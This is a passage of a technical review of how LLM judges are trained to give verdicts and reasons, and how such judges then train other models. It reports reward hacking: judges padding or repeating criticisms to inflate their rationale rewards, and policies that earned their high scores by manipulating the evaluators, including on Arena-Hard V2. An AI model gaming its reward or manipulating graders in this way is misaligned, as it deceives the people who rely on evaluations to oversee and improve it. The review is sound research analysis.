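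Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 with each reward and kept everything else the same. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

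Most of the improvement is on JudgeBench, with gains of about 32 and 22 pairs out of 350. The gains on RM-Bench are small enough to be partly due to chance, but all four results improved.

Wang and colleagues highlight the improvement on code and conclude that training on verdicts alone doesn't teach a judge what makes code correct. The evidence for this is thin. JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs. The larger judge got eight more of them right, and the smaller judge got two more. On RM-Bench, the larger judge improved twice as much in chat as in code.

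The verdict reward was almost the same in both runs throughout training, so the extra accuracy shows up mainly on unfamiliar pairs. The experiment can't distinguish between two explanations for this. The outcome-only judge may have learned shortcuts that work on HelpSteer3 but fail elsewhere, or the other judge may have benefited from a reward that used the annotators' comments as well as their labels.

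The judge's reasons clearly improved on HelpSteer3, where rationale consistency rose from 0.25 before training to 0.37, close to the scores of the best general models. Outcome-only training had lowered it. A smaller Qwen model did the matching during training and DeepSeek-R1 did it in this test, so the judge hadn't just learned to satisfy one matcher.

On creative writing, which was not part of the training, the gain was much smaller, from 0.239 to 0.253. Outcome-only training had lowered this figure considerably, so the new reward mostly prevented a decline in an unfamiliar subject. Part of the larger gain on HelpSteer3 probably comes from the model learning what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention. For instance, one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons, because it would rarely match a list that contains only faults.

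Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the reward did not depend on the verdict. The paper gives no figures for this run.

### Stopping long and vague lists

A weakness of average precision as a reward is that adding a reason to the end of the list can raise the score but never lower it. In the example above, finding the fourth human reason at rank 20 would still add 0.05. Wang and colleagues fixed the number of reasons in their tests but not in training. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen and colleagues built a limit into the reward.

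Their judge writes its rationale in four stages:

1. It lists the differences between the responses, quotes the relevant passages, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
2. It turns the material differences into criteria.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion and records A, B or a tie.
4. It weighs these results and gives its verdict.

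The judge first learned this format from examples written by a much larger Qwen model, which carried out each stage separately and was never given the label. For the criteria stage, the larger model was given only the prompt and the list of differences, not the responses, which made it harder to tailor the criteria to one response. Chen and colleagues then discarded examples with wrong verdicts or inaccurate quotations. The trained judge, however, writes all four stages in one pass with both responses in view, so it could still pick a winner first and choose criteria that support that verdict.

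The larger model's material differences and criteria also serve as the reference list for reinforcement learning. If the reference list has $K$ items and the judge makes $M$ claims, only the first $L = \min(M, K)$ claims count. A matching model gives each claim a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for how well it fits a reference item, and each claim and each item can appear in only one match. The reward is

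$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}$$

With four reference items, a judge that makes ten claims gets credit only for its first four. If three of those match fully, it scores 0.75. A judge that makes two claims can score at most 0.5, so the reward doesn't favor writing too little either.

Chen and colleagues tested each part of the design by removing it. All the judges in the table are based on Qwen3-8B, and all figures except those in the last column are percentages.

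| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness | Differences listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| Verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 | 2.5 |
| Scores added, not multiplied | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| No cap on claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| No one-to-one matching | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

When the two scores are added, a judge that picks the wrong response can still be rewarded for plausible commentary. This version had the lowest accuracy of those that reward reasons. Without the cap, the judge listed more than twice as many differences, but its accuracy fell by less than a point, so the cap mainly prevents padding. Without one-to-one matching, a vague claim can match several reference items, and spurious correctness nearly doubled. The accuracy differences are small and come from single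 runs, so spurious correctness is stronger evidence that multiplying the scores and matching one-to-one help.

This comparison is in one way fairer than the one by Wang and colleagues, because the outcome-only judge had also learned from good examples first. On HelpSteer3, the full reward raised recall of core evidence from 68.3% after imitation to 79.6%, and accuracy from 74.5% to 77.7%. The paper calls the model-written reference evidence human-verified, but the filter it describes checks only the verdict against the human label and the quotations against the responses.

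The four-stage format may also hurt accuracy in mathematics. On RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, the finished judge scored 75.9%, while a version of JudgeLRM built on the same base model scored 86.4%. In chat, the finished judge scored higher, with 73.1% against 54.2%. Listing differences seems to suit open-ended requests better than problems the judge could solve itself. *ConsistRM* also reports 75.8% on RM-Bench for untrained Qwen3-8B, almost the same as the finished RIGHTDIFF judge. The prompts differ, but imitation may have lowered the judge's accuracy before the new reward restored it.

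### Requirement or bonus

In R-Align, a method from Lai and colleagues, a judge earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and its rationale covers the deciding factors in a reference judgement, and 0 otherwise. A second model extracts those factors from the reference, looks for them in the judge's rationale, and accepts or rejects the rationale.

They compared this reward with an outcome reward on the same data. The table shows percentages.

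| Judge | Test | Accuracy, verdict only | Accuracy, R-Align | Spurious correctness, verdict only | Spurious correctness, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
| 8B | RewardBench 2 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| 8B | PPE Preference | 63.7 | 63.6 | 47.4 | 34.9 |
| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| 14B | RewardBench 2 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
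| 14B | PPE Preference | 65.7 | 65.7 | 45.7 | 26.9 |

The reasons improved in all six rows, but accuracy changed by less than a point in five of them. Better reasons evidently don't always lead to better verdicts, at least on tests like these. The reasons may have improved partly because the models learned what Gemini 3 Pro tends to mention, since it wrote the references for both training and testing.

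RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, adds a bonus for good reasons to the reward for a correct verdict. Wang and colleagues give −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct verdict, and $1 + \lambda$ for a correct verdict with good reasons, where $\lambda$ is at most 1. Reasons count as good if their F1 similarity to the human critique is above 0.5. F1 combines the share of human points that the judge recovers with the share of the judge's points that match. If the human critique has four points and the judge makes five, three of which match, the shares are 0.75 and 0.60. The F1 score is 0.67, which is high enough for the bonus if the verdict is also correct.

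The designs differ most in how they treat a judge that gets only one part right:

| Reward | Right verdict, good reasons | Right verdict, poor reasons | Wrong verdict, good reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scores multiplied | Up to 1 | Near 0 | 0 |
| All or nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus | $1 + \lambda$ | 1 | 0 |

With the bonus, a correct verdict still earns some reward when its reasons differ from the annotator's. This is safer when the human critique is incomplete, but it also rewards lucky guesses. When every verdict in a group is correct, the size of $\lambda$ hardly matters, because GRPO standardises rewards within the group, so a small bonus produces advantages about as large as a big one would.

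Removing the bonus lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's score on all seven tests. The paper reports averages of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but its seven scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. When Wang and colleagues also gave the bonus for wrong verdicts, the average was 62.8%, which agrees with *RIGHTDIFF*'s finding that the reward for reasons should depend on a correct verdict.

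On HelpSteer3, the judge with the bonus also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the outcome-only judge. The outcome-only judge relied on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the judge with the bonus used more critical words, such as "unusable" and "incorrect". This suggests that the judge with the bonus depends less on stock phrases, although a wider vocabulary doesn't make its criticisms true.

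### Doing without reference reasons

A judge may give a good reason that the annotator never wrote down. *Judging the Justification* therefore scores each rationale against the two responses, not against a reference, in a method called DeCert. It treats the rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that should be enough to justify the verdict, and gives it three scores:

- Soundness measures whether the evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows from earlier claims. A conclusion is only as sound as its weakest premise.
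- Coverage measures how many of the important issues the rationale addresses. A language model lists up to six issues beforehand, without seeing any rationale or verdict.
- Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to settle the choice.

The method computes the third score by assuming the worst about any criterion the rationale leaves out. For general prompts, correctness and instruction-following have weights of 0.30 each, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale establishes that A is better on the first two and doesn't mention the others. In the worst case, B is better on both, and A's lead is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.20. The lead can range from −1 to 1, and the method rescales it to a score of 0.60. If the rationale had established only that A was more correct, the worst-case lead would be −0.40 and the score 0.30.

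The overall quality of a rationale is the geometric mean of the three scores, so high scores on two can't make up for a very low score on the third. The researchers sampled eight judgements per pair, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and used them for supervised training followed by DPO. Where the verdicts differed, they always ranked a correct judgement above a wrong one. Where all eight were correct, they ranked the best rationale above the worst, provided the gap in quality was large enough. About 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs were of this second kind.

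Compared with outcome-only training on data from the same source, the method raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 63.3% to 67.0% for a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B and from 73.5% to 76.2% for one based on Qwen3-8B. It also raised position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 39.1% to 42.6% for the Llama judge and from 48.3% to 52.0% for the Qwen judge, a gain of about a dozen pairs each. The rationales also matched human reasons better, although the training used no human reasons. Average precision on the HelpSteer3 lists was 0.206 for the base model, 0.221 after training without the all-correct pairs, and 0.262 after training with them.

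In the most informative test, the researchers made a small edit to one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed with it. After training, the Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. Its rationales therefore depend more on what the responses contain. The researchers accept that this doesn't show that the rationales reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

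A simpler approach is to check only whether the rationale and verdict agree. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a judge for responses to questions about images and found that it would sometimes argue for response 2 and then answer "1". They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model check for agreement and used the reward

$$R = R_{\text{result}} \times (1 + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}) + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

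where each term on the right is 1 or 0. With the correct format, a correct verdict earns 2.0 if it agrees with the reasoning and 1.5 if it doesn't, while a wrong verdict earns 0.5 either way. If agreement earned its own reward, the judge could do fairly well by being consistently wrong. This check catches open contradictions but not bad arguments, and a judge could satisfy it by picking a winner first and then praising it.

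*ConsistRM* replaces the preference label in the reward with one derived from the judge's current verdicts on a pair and the pair's labels from earlier in training. Each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1. If five of eight rollouts choose A, the current average is +0.25. If one of the four earlier labels was A and three were B, the past average is −0.5. The two averages sum to −0.25, so the new label is B, and the method penalises the five rollouts that chose A. It also gives a bonus of 0.1 to rollouts that match the label and whose critiques most resemble the others in the group.

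For Qwen3-8B, this averaged 73.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 72.5% for ordinary training on human labels. The judge's own labels agreed with the human ones 80% of the time at the start and 91.5% at the end. But the method still needs annotated data, because it used human labels once to remove the pairs that the untrained judge got right in all eight attempts.

Agreement is also a poor test of whether reasons are sound. If all eight rollouts make the same mistake, the method will usually accept their verdict as the label. The rewards then differ only by the 0.1 bonus, but GRPO's normalization scales that difference up to the size of a full reward difference. The judge therefore learns to make its critiques more alike, whether or not they are true.

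### A language model inside the reward

Human critiques are the best-founded standard for a judge's reasons, but they are scarce. In the RM-NLHF training data, only about 36,000 of 164,000 pairs have them, all from HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues first tried rewarding reasons where critiques existed and rewarding only the verdict elsewhere, but this worked worse than ignoring reasons altogether. They then trained a scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for pairs without critiques. They had to keep retraining it alongside the judge, because a frozen version became less accurate as the judge's writing changed.

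Developers can have strong models write the missing reasons, as was done for R-Align and RIGHTDIFF. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues doubt that this is a good substitute, because even the best models miss most of the reasons humans give. Incomplete human lists may explain part of that gap, but a judge trained on a model's reasons still learns to prioritize the reasons that model gives, which may differ from those that decided the human preference.

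The model that compares reasons can also make mistakes. RM-NLHF tested several ways of automating the comparison on 49 critiques labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. When asked directly whether a critique was correct, GPT-5 mini agreed with the human labels 49% of the time, no better than chance. When it instead compared the critique's main points with those in human critiques, agreement rose to 86%. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that a method without references, such as DeCert, depends heavily on breaking the question into simpler checks.

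With an outcome reward, the judge can affect its score only by choosing A or B. Once a language model grades the rationale, the judge can also raise its score by writing text that the model overrates. In the RM-NLHF project, Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made, and the judge learned to list far too many criticisms. They switched to F1, which also penalises unmatched points, but in long runs the judge began to repeat the same criticism, and its reward for reasons rose while its reward for verdicts fell.

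Making the bonus depend on a correct verdict limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and a judge is right 75% of the time, with a bonus on 40% of its correct verdicts. Its average reward is 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05. If it finds a trick that raises the bonus rate to 90% but lowers its accuracy to 70%, its average reward rises to 0.70 × 1.9 = 1.33, so training would favour the trick. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the similarity model to look for repeated points first. This blocks one exploit, but a developer would have to notice the next one before blocking it.

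The extra model also slows training. For the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF judge, one training step took 156 seconds with an outcome reward and 289 seconds when the program graded the critiques afterwards. Grading them while the judge was still writing other rollouts cut this to 196 seconds, about a quarter longer than with the outcome reward.

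## How trained judges perform when they train other models

On a benchmark, a judge compares responses that other models wrote before the test. When the judge supplies the rewards for training a policy, the policy's responses shift towards whatever the judge scores highly. A mistake by the judge that hardly matters on a benchmark can then affect almost everything the policy writes.

Suppose 1% of responses contain a stock phrase that has no effect on quality, and a judge always prefers a response with the phrase to one without it. Only about 2% of random pairs contain the phrase in exactly one response. The judge gets half of those wrong, so the flaw lowers its accuracy by about one percentage point. But when the judge is used to train another model, it keeps rewarding the phrase, and the model uses it more and more until nearly every response contains it.

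It also matters which pairs the judge gets wrong. Raychev and colleagues show this for DPO, which makes the winning response in a pair more likely and the losing one less likely. Let $\Delta$ measure how much more the policy favours the better response than a frozen copy of the policy does. The loss is $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ if the judge picks the better response and $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ if it picks the worse one. Since $\sigma(u) + \sigma(-u) = 1$, the two gradients differ by

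$$\nabla\ell_- - \nabla\ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

The effect of a mistake therefore depends on $\nabla\Delta$, which differs from pair to pair. Mistakes that pull the policy in unrelated directions partly cancel, but mistakes that share a bias, such as favouring longer stories, add up, so two judges that are both right 80% of the time can train very different policies.

### Answer-only judges and story writing

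To tell whether a policy is improving or only exploiting its judge, researchers need an evaluator that takes no part in the training. Human ratings at every stage would be expensive, so the two largest studies use a bigger language model as a reference. The judges learn from this model's labels, and it later rates the policies. If a policy's rating from its own judge rises while the reference's rating falls, the policy is exploiting the judge's errors.

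Raychev and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter evaluator that had labelled the story pairs for their judges as the reference. They then used the judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to train Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. They trained the policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses to compare. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the program dropped any pair whose two verdicts cancelled out.

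The researchers saved a set of the policy's stories every ten steps for about 460 steps. They used the reference to compare these sets and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 300 points to 85%.

The reasoning judges had been more accurate than the answer-only judges on fixed pairs at every size. The table shows by how much the policies trained with answer-only judges outperformed those trained with reasoning judges, with sizes in billions of parameters.

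| Policy | Judge | Lead at the highest rating | 95% interval | Lead over the five best ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 | −19 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 | 94 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 | 24 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 | 159 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 | 141 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 | 25 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 | 193 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 | 243 |

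The answer-only judge trained the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points at the peak. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons, and each row compares a single training run of each kind. Ratings also fluctuate widely. In a related experiment, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 within ten steps, a jump as large as the average lead.

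Policies trained by reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and a policy of the same size, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 501. These figures imply that the judge would pick the later stories over the earlier ones 72% of the time, while the reference would pick the earlier ones 85% of the time.

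Further training can make a judge more accurate but less useful for training other models. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was right on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 steps of GRPO and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. This experiment used 40,000 prompts instead of the 90,000 in the main runs. A single comparison doesn't show that stopping early is generally better, but it gives developers a reason to train policies with several versions of a judge before choosing one.

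The size of the judge mattered about as much as whether it reasoned. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,719 when trained by the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge, compared with 1,488 when trained by the 4-billion one, so it can be useful for a judge to be larger than the policy it trains. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, with peaks of 1,507 at 8 billion parameters and 1,451 at 14 billion. In a rough fit to all 16 runs, doubling the judge's size added 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning ones. An answer-only judge also needs much less compute to run, because it writes only its verdict, and a developer could use the difference to run a bigger judge.

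Stronger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. When trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

### What the reference may have favoured

The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so this experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself made the judges worse at training policies.

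A more serious problem is that the reference was itself an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share quirks with the answer-only judges that the reasoning judges lack. For instance, the reference and the answer-only judges might both revert to preferences they had before training when they score unfamiliar stories. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest comparing the reference with the untrained model it came from, but they haven't run that test.

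A second evaluator, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared the best-rated stories from both kinds of policy on 40 prompts for each judge size. The policies trained with answer-only judges won 17 of 40 comparisons when the judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. Overall, they won 42 of 80, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 63%.

Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, which is fair about the direction of the difference. But the original ratings imply about 27 wins in the first setting and 33 in the second, or 60 of 80, so the second evaluator's results give little support for an advantage as large as the reference showed. The second evaluator had different instructions and received each pair in only one order, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

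A policy could also earn high ratings without varying its writing. When both the policy and the answer-only judge had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's best-rated stories began with the same line. This repetition would bother someone who asked for ten stories, though it might not bother a reader who saw only one.

### Reasoning judges with a reasoning reference

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment seven months earlier and got the opposite ranking. Their reference was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length before it gives a score. They used Qwen3 judges to train three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, on general instructions. The policies learned by GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. If a judge gives score $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the reward was the expected score,

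$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

which distinguishes between responses more finely than a single whole number.

Nearly all the policies scored close to the maximum from their own judge, but their scores from the reference depended on how the judge had been trained. In the table, agreement is between the judge and the reference on fixed responses, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference's scores for the policies |
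|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Answer-only, 14B, with rubrics from the reference | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, distillation first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, distillation first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

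Agreement on fixed responses predicted these outcomes poorly. The judge with the highest agreement in the table trained policies that the reference eventually scored badly. Two reasoning judges with almost identical agreement, 86.0 and 85.9, had opposite results, and only the judge with 85.9 had learned from the reference's reasoning.

Larger answer-only judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline that followed, but didn't prevent that decline. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of four strengths. Among the distilled judges, those that imitated shorter reasoning did worse. A policy whose judge wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning declined more severely than one whose judge wrote about 200, and neither did as well on average as policies whose judges wrote about 980.

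The reference's high scores did not reflect good responses. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 responses from the Llama policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge, and all of them earned their scores by manipulating the evaluator instead of helping the user. Adding warnings to the reference's instructions didn't solve the problem. The policies' scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the policies had learned a strategy that raised them.

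The manipulation also worked on a different evaluator. Arena-Hard V2 is a benchmark that uses a language model to compare responses with those of a fixed opponent. With GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, the same 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, about level with DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general prompts. Another Llama policy, trained by a judge that compared responses in pairs, also relied on manipulation. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost the same as OpenAI's o3.

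Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective and that this requires access to the reference's reasoning. Their results support this if "effective" means earning high scores from the reference, but they don't show that reasoning judges train better policies. A distilled judge probably copies the reference's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learns to exploit the judge can also exploit the reference. The answer-only judges had weaknesses that the reference didn't share, so the reference could detect the exploitation.

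### Explaining the disagreement

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the ranking:

| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Qwen3 32B, answer-only | gpt-oss-120b, with long reasoning |
| Training of the main reasoning judges | GRPO only | Distillation from the reference, then GRPO |
| Task | Stories | General instructions |
| Judge's output | A choice between two stories | Mostly a score for one response |
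| Policy training | Online DPO, about 460 steps | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps |

Distillation is the most likely explanation. The reasoning judges in the story experiment had never imitated a reference's reasoning, so they most closely resemble the judges that Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone. Those judges did no better than answer-only ones. The two studies' results are therefore compatible for the one kind of reasoning judge that both tested.

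In both studies, the judges that worked most like the reference did best. Answer-only judges won when the reference gave only an answer, and distilled reasoning judges won when the reference reasoned. This could be a coincidence, but it would also happen if a judge's success depended partly on missing the same flaws as the reference. Researchers could check by having each reference rate the other study's policies, and by having people rate the policies from both studies. Neither study collected human ratings of the policies' responses.

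The length of training may matter too. Each policy in the story experiment wrote about 177,000 stories, while each policy trained for the full 1,200 steps in the other experiment wrote at least 1.2 million responses and so had many more chances to find an exploit. The sharp rise in scores came after step 700, and the main story runs ended before they reached the step where it occurred. If the story runs had been longer, the policies from answer-only judges might also have declined.

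### Judges that learned from reasons

If a judge relies on shortcuts, a policy can learn to use them, so a judge with better reasons might be harder to exploit. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues tested this by training one policy with an outcome-only judge and another with a judge whose reward also depended on matching human reasons. Both judges were 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and both policies started from the base version of the same model after a small amount of supervised training. The table shows the policies' scores on Arena-Hard V2 in per cent, with confidence intervals in brackets.

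| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6 (11.0 to 13.9) | 41.1 (38.8 to 43.3) |
| Outcome-only judge | 19.1 (17.5 to 20.9) | 62.0 (60.3 to 63.6) |
| Judge also rewarded for its reasons | 21.2 (19.6 to 23.4) | 69.1 (67.5 to 71.0) |

Training with the judge that gave better reasons produced the better policy on both parts, though the intervals for the hard prompts overlap. Training with the outcome-only judge was enough to get about three quarters of the total improvement on each part. A judge can therefore be useful even when its own training has made its reasons worse.

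Wang and colleagues think the difference is larger in creative writing because the prompts contain requirements that are easy to overlook, such as word limits and elements a story must include. A judge that checks these would be less easily satisfied by a story that merely looks good. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by counting how often each policy met the requirements. The judge with better reasons had also been more accurate on fixed pairs, so the accuracy of its verdicts alone might explain the gain. Because a language model grades Arena-Hard, a higher score could also mean that the policy had learned to appeal to such graders.

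In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen and colleagues used their judges, which also learned from rewards for their reasons, to choose the preferred responses for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. They compared the resulting policies with ones trained on preferences from other sources. The table gives win rates in per cent on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, another benchmark graded by a language model. The last column corrects for the grader's tendency to favour long responses.

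| Source of preferences | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o, scoring each response | 51.0 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Skywork, a scalar model | 55.1 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| RubricRM, a rubric-based judge | 52.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 |
| RIGHTDIFF, 4B | 53.8 | 45.8 | 41.6 |
| RIGHTDIFF, 8B | 56.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 |

The 8-billion-parameter RIGHTDIFF judge comes first in every column, but it leads the next best source by at most 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. The scalar model does nearly as well and takes much less compute to run.

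Controlling for response length lowers the win rate of the 8-billion-parameter RIGHTDIFF policy by 4.6 points, compared with 3.3 for the Skywork policy and 5.7 for the RubricRM policy. These results don't support Chen and colleagues' claim that their judge avoids rewarding length and that policies from other sources lose ground once length is controlled. The RIGHTDIFF policy still has the highest corrected score, so its advantage doesn't come only from longer responses.

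This experiment can't show whether rewarding the reasons helped, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a policy with their own outcome-only judge. It also appears to use preferences collected once, before training. If so, the policy couldn't try new responses and find the judge's weaknesses, which makes this an easier test than online training.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

How a developer converts a judge's verdicts into rewards also affects the policy. GRPO needs a number for each response, but many judges only name the better of two. A common solution is to compare each response with a standard one from the same policy and use the probability the judge assigns to the new response being better as the reward.

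In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues argue that using a judge's probabilities as rewards wastes much of what the judge can do. After writing out its reasoning, a judge usually puts nearly all the probability on one verdict. In a related judge that rates one response at a time, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9, so a slightly better response and a far better one received nearly the same reward. Wang and colleagues also trained a generative judge that was clearly better than a scalar model at ranking responses on benchmarks. But when they used its probabilities as rewards, the resulting policy scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 30.5% for the policy trained with the scalar model.

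Ranking-based reward construction uses only the judge's verdicts. In the self-competitive version, the judge compares every pair of responses in a group, and each response earns a reward of 0.1 for every comparison it wins. If four responses win three, two, one and no comparisons, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The policy then learns from the whole ranking, including the difference between the second-best response and the third.

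Sometimes the judge's verdicts form a circle. Suppose it compares each pair eight times and prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each response wins one comparison, so all three would get the same reward and the policy would learn nothing. The method instead picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes. The order A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes, fewer than any other, so A gets credit for two wins, B for one and C for none. In practice, a faster approximation fixes the order of the most lopsided pairs first. Without this adjustment, scores on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

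In the anchor-guided version, the judge compares each new response with a fixed set of anchors, which are responses that a separate copy of the model wrote before training. The reward is proportional to the number of anchors the response beats. Because the anchors don't change, the standard stays the same as the policy improves. But a policy that beat every anchor every time would get the same reward for all its responses and stop learning.

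The table shows percentage scores for Llama 3.1 8B policies that reason before they answer and were trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models. MMLU-Redux tests knowledge, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard V2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 | – |
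| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Judge, probabilities | 35.8 | 7.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Judge, self-competitive ranking | 38.7 | 9.0 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Judge, anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Judge, anchors and 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 56.9 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

Both ranking methods beat probability-based rewards on all four tests with the same judge. They also avoided most or all of the loss of knowledge that the other two rewards caused. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain. With 3-billion-parameter judges and the same number of judgements, probability-based rewards reached at most 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while self-competitive ranking reached 36.4% and anchor-based ranking reached 35.8%.

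Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to reduce the number of comparisons, but anchors do so only when there are fewer than about half as many anchors as responses in a group. With eight anchors and eight responses, as in the main experiments, anchors require 64 comparisons per prompt and self-competitive ranking requires 28. Training with anchors was still faster, which they attribute to preparing the anchors in advance.

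None of the judges in these experiments had been trained with reinforcement learning. The same conversion should work for a judge like RM-R1 or J1, which also picks a winner, but the paper doesn't test one.

A better way to convert pairwise judgments into rewards doesn't make the judge harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues trained a policy with a pairwise judge and rewarded each response by its win rate against the others in its group, which is the self-competitive reward up to a constant factor. The policy nearly matched o3 on Arena-Hard V2 through manipulation.
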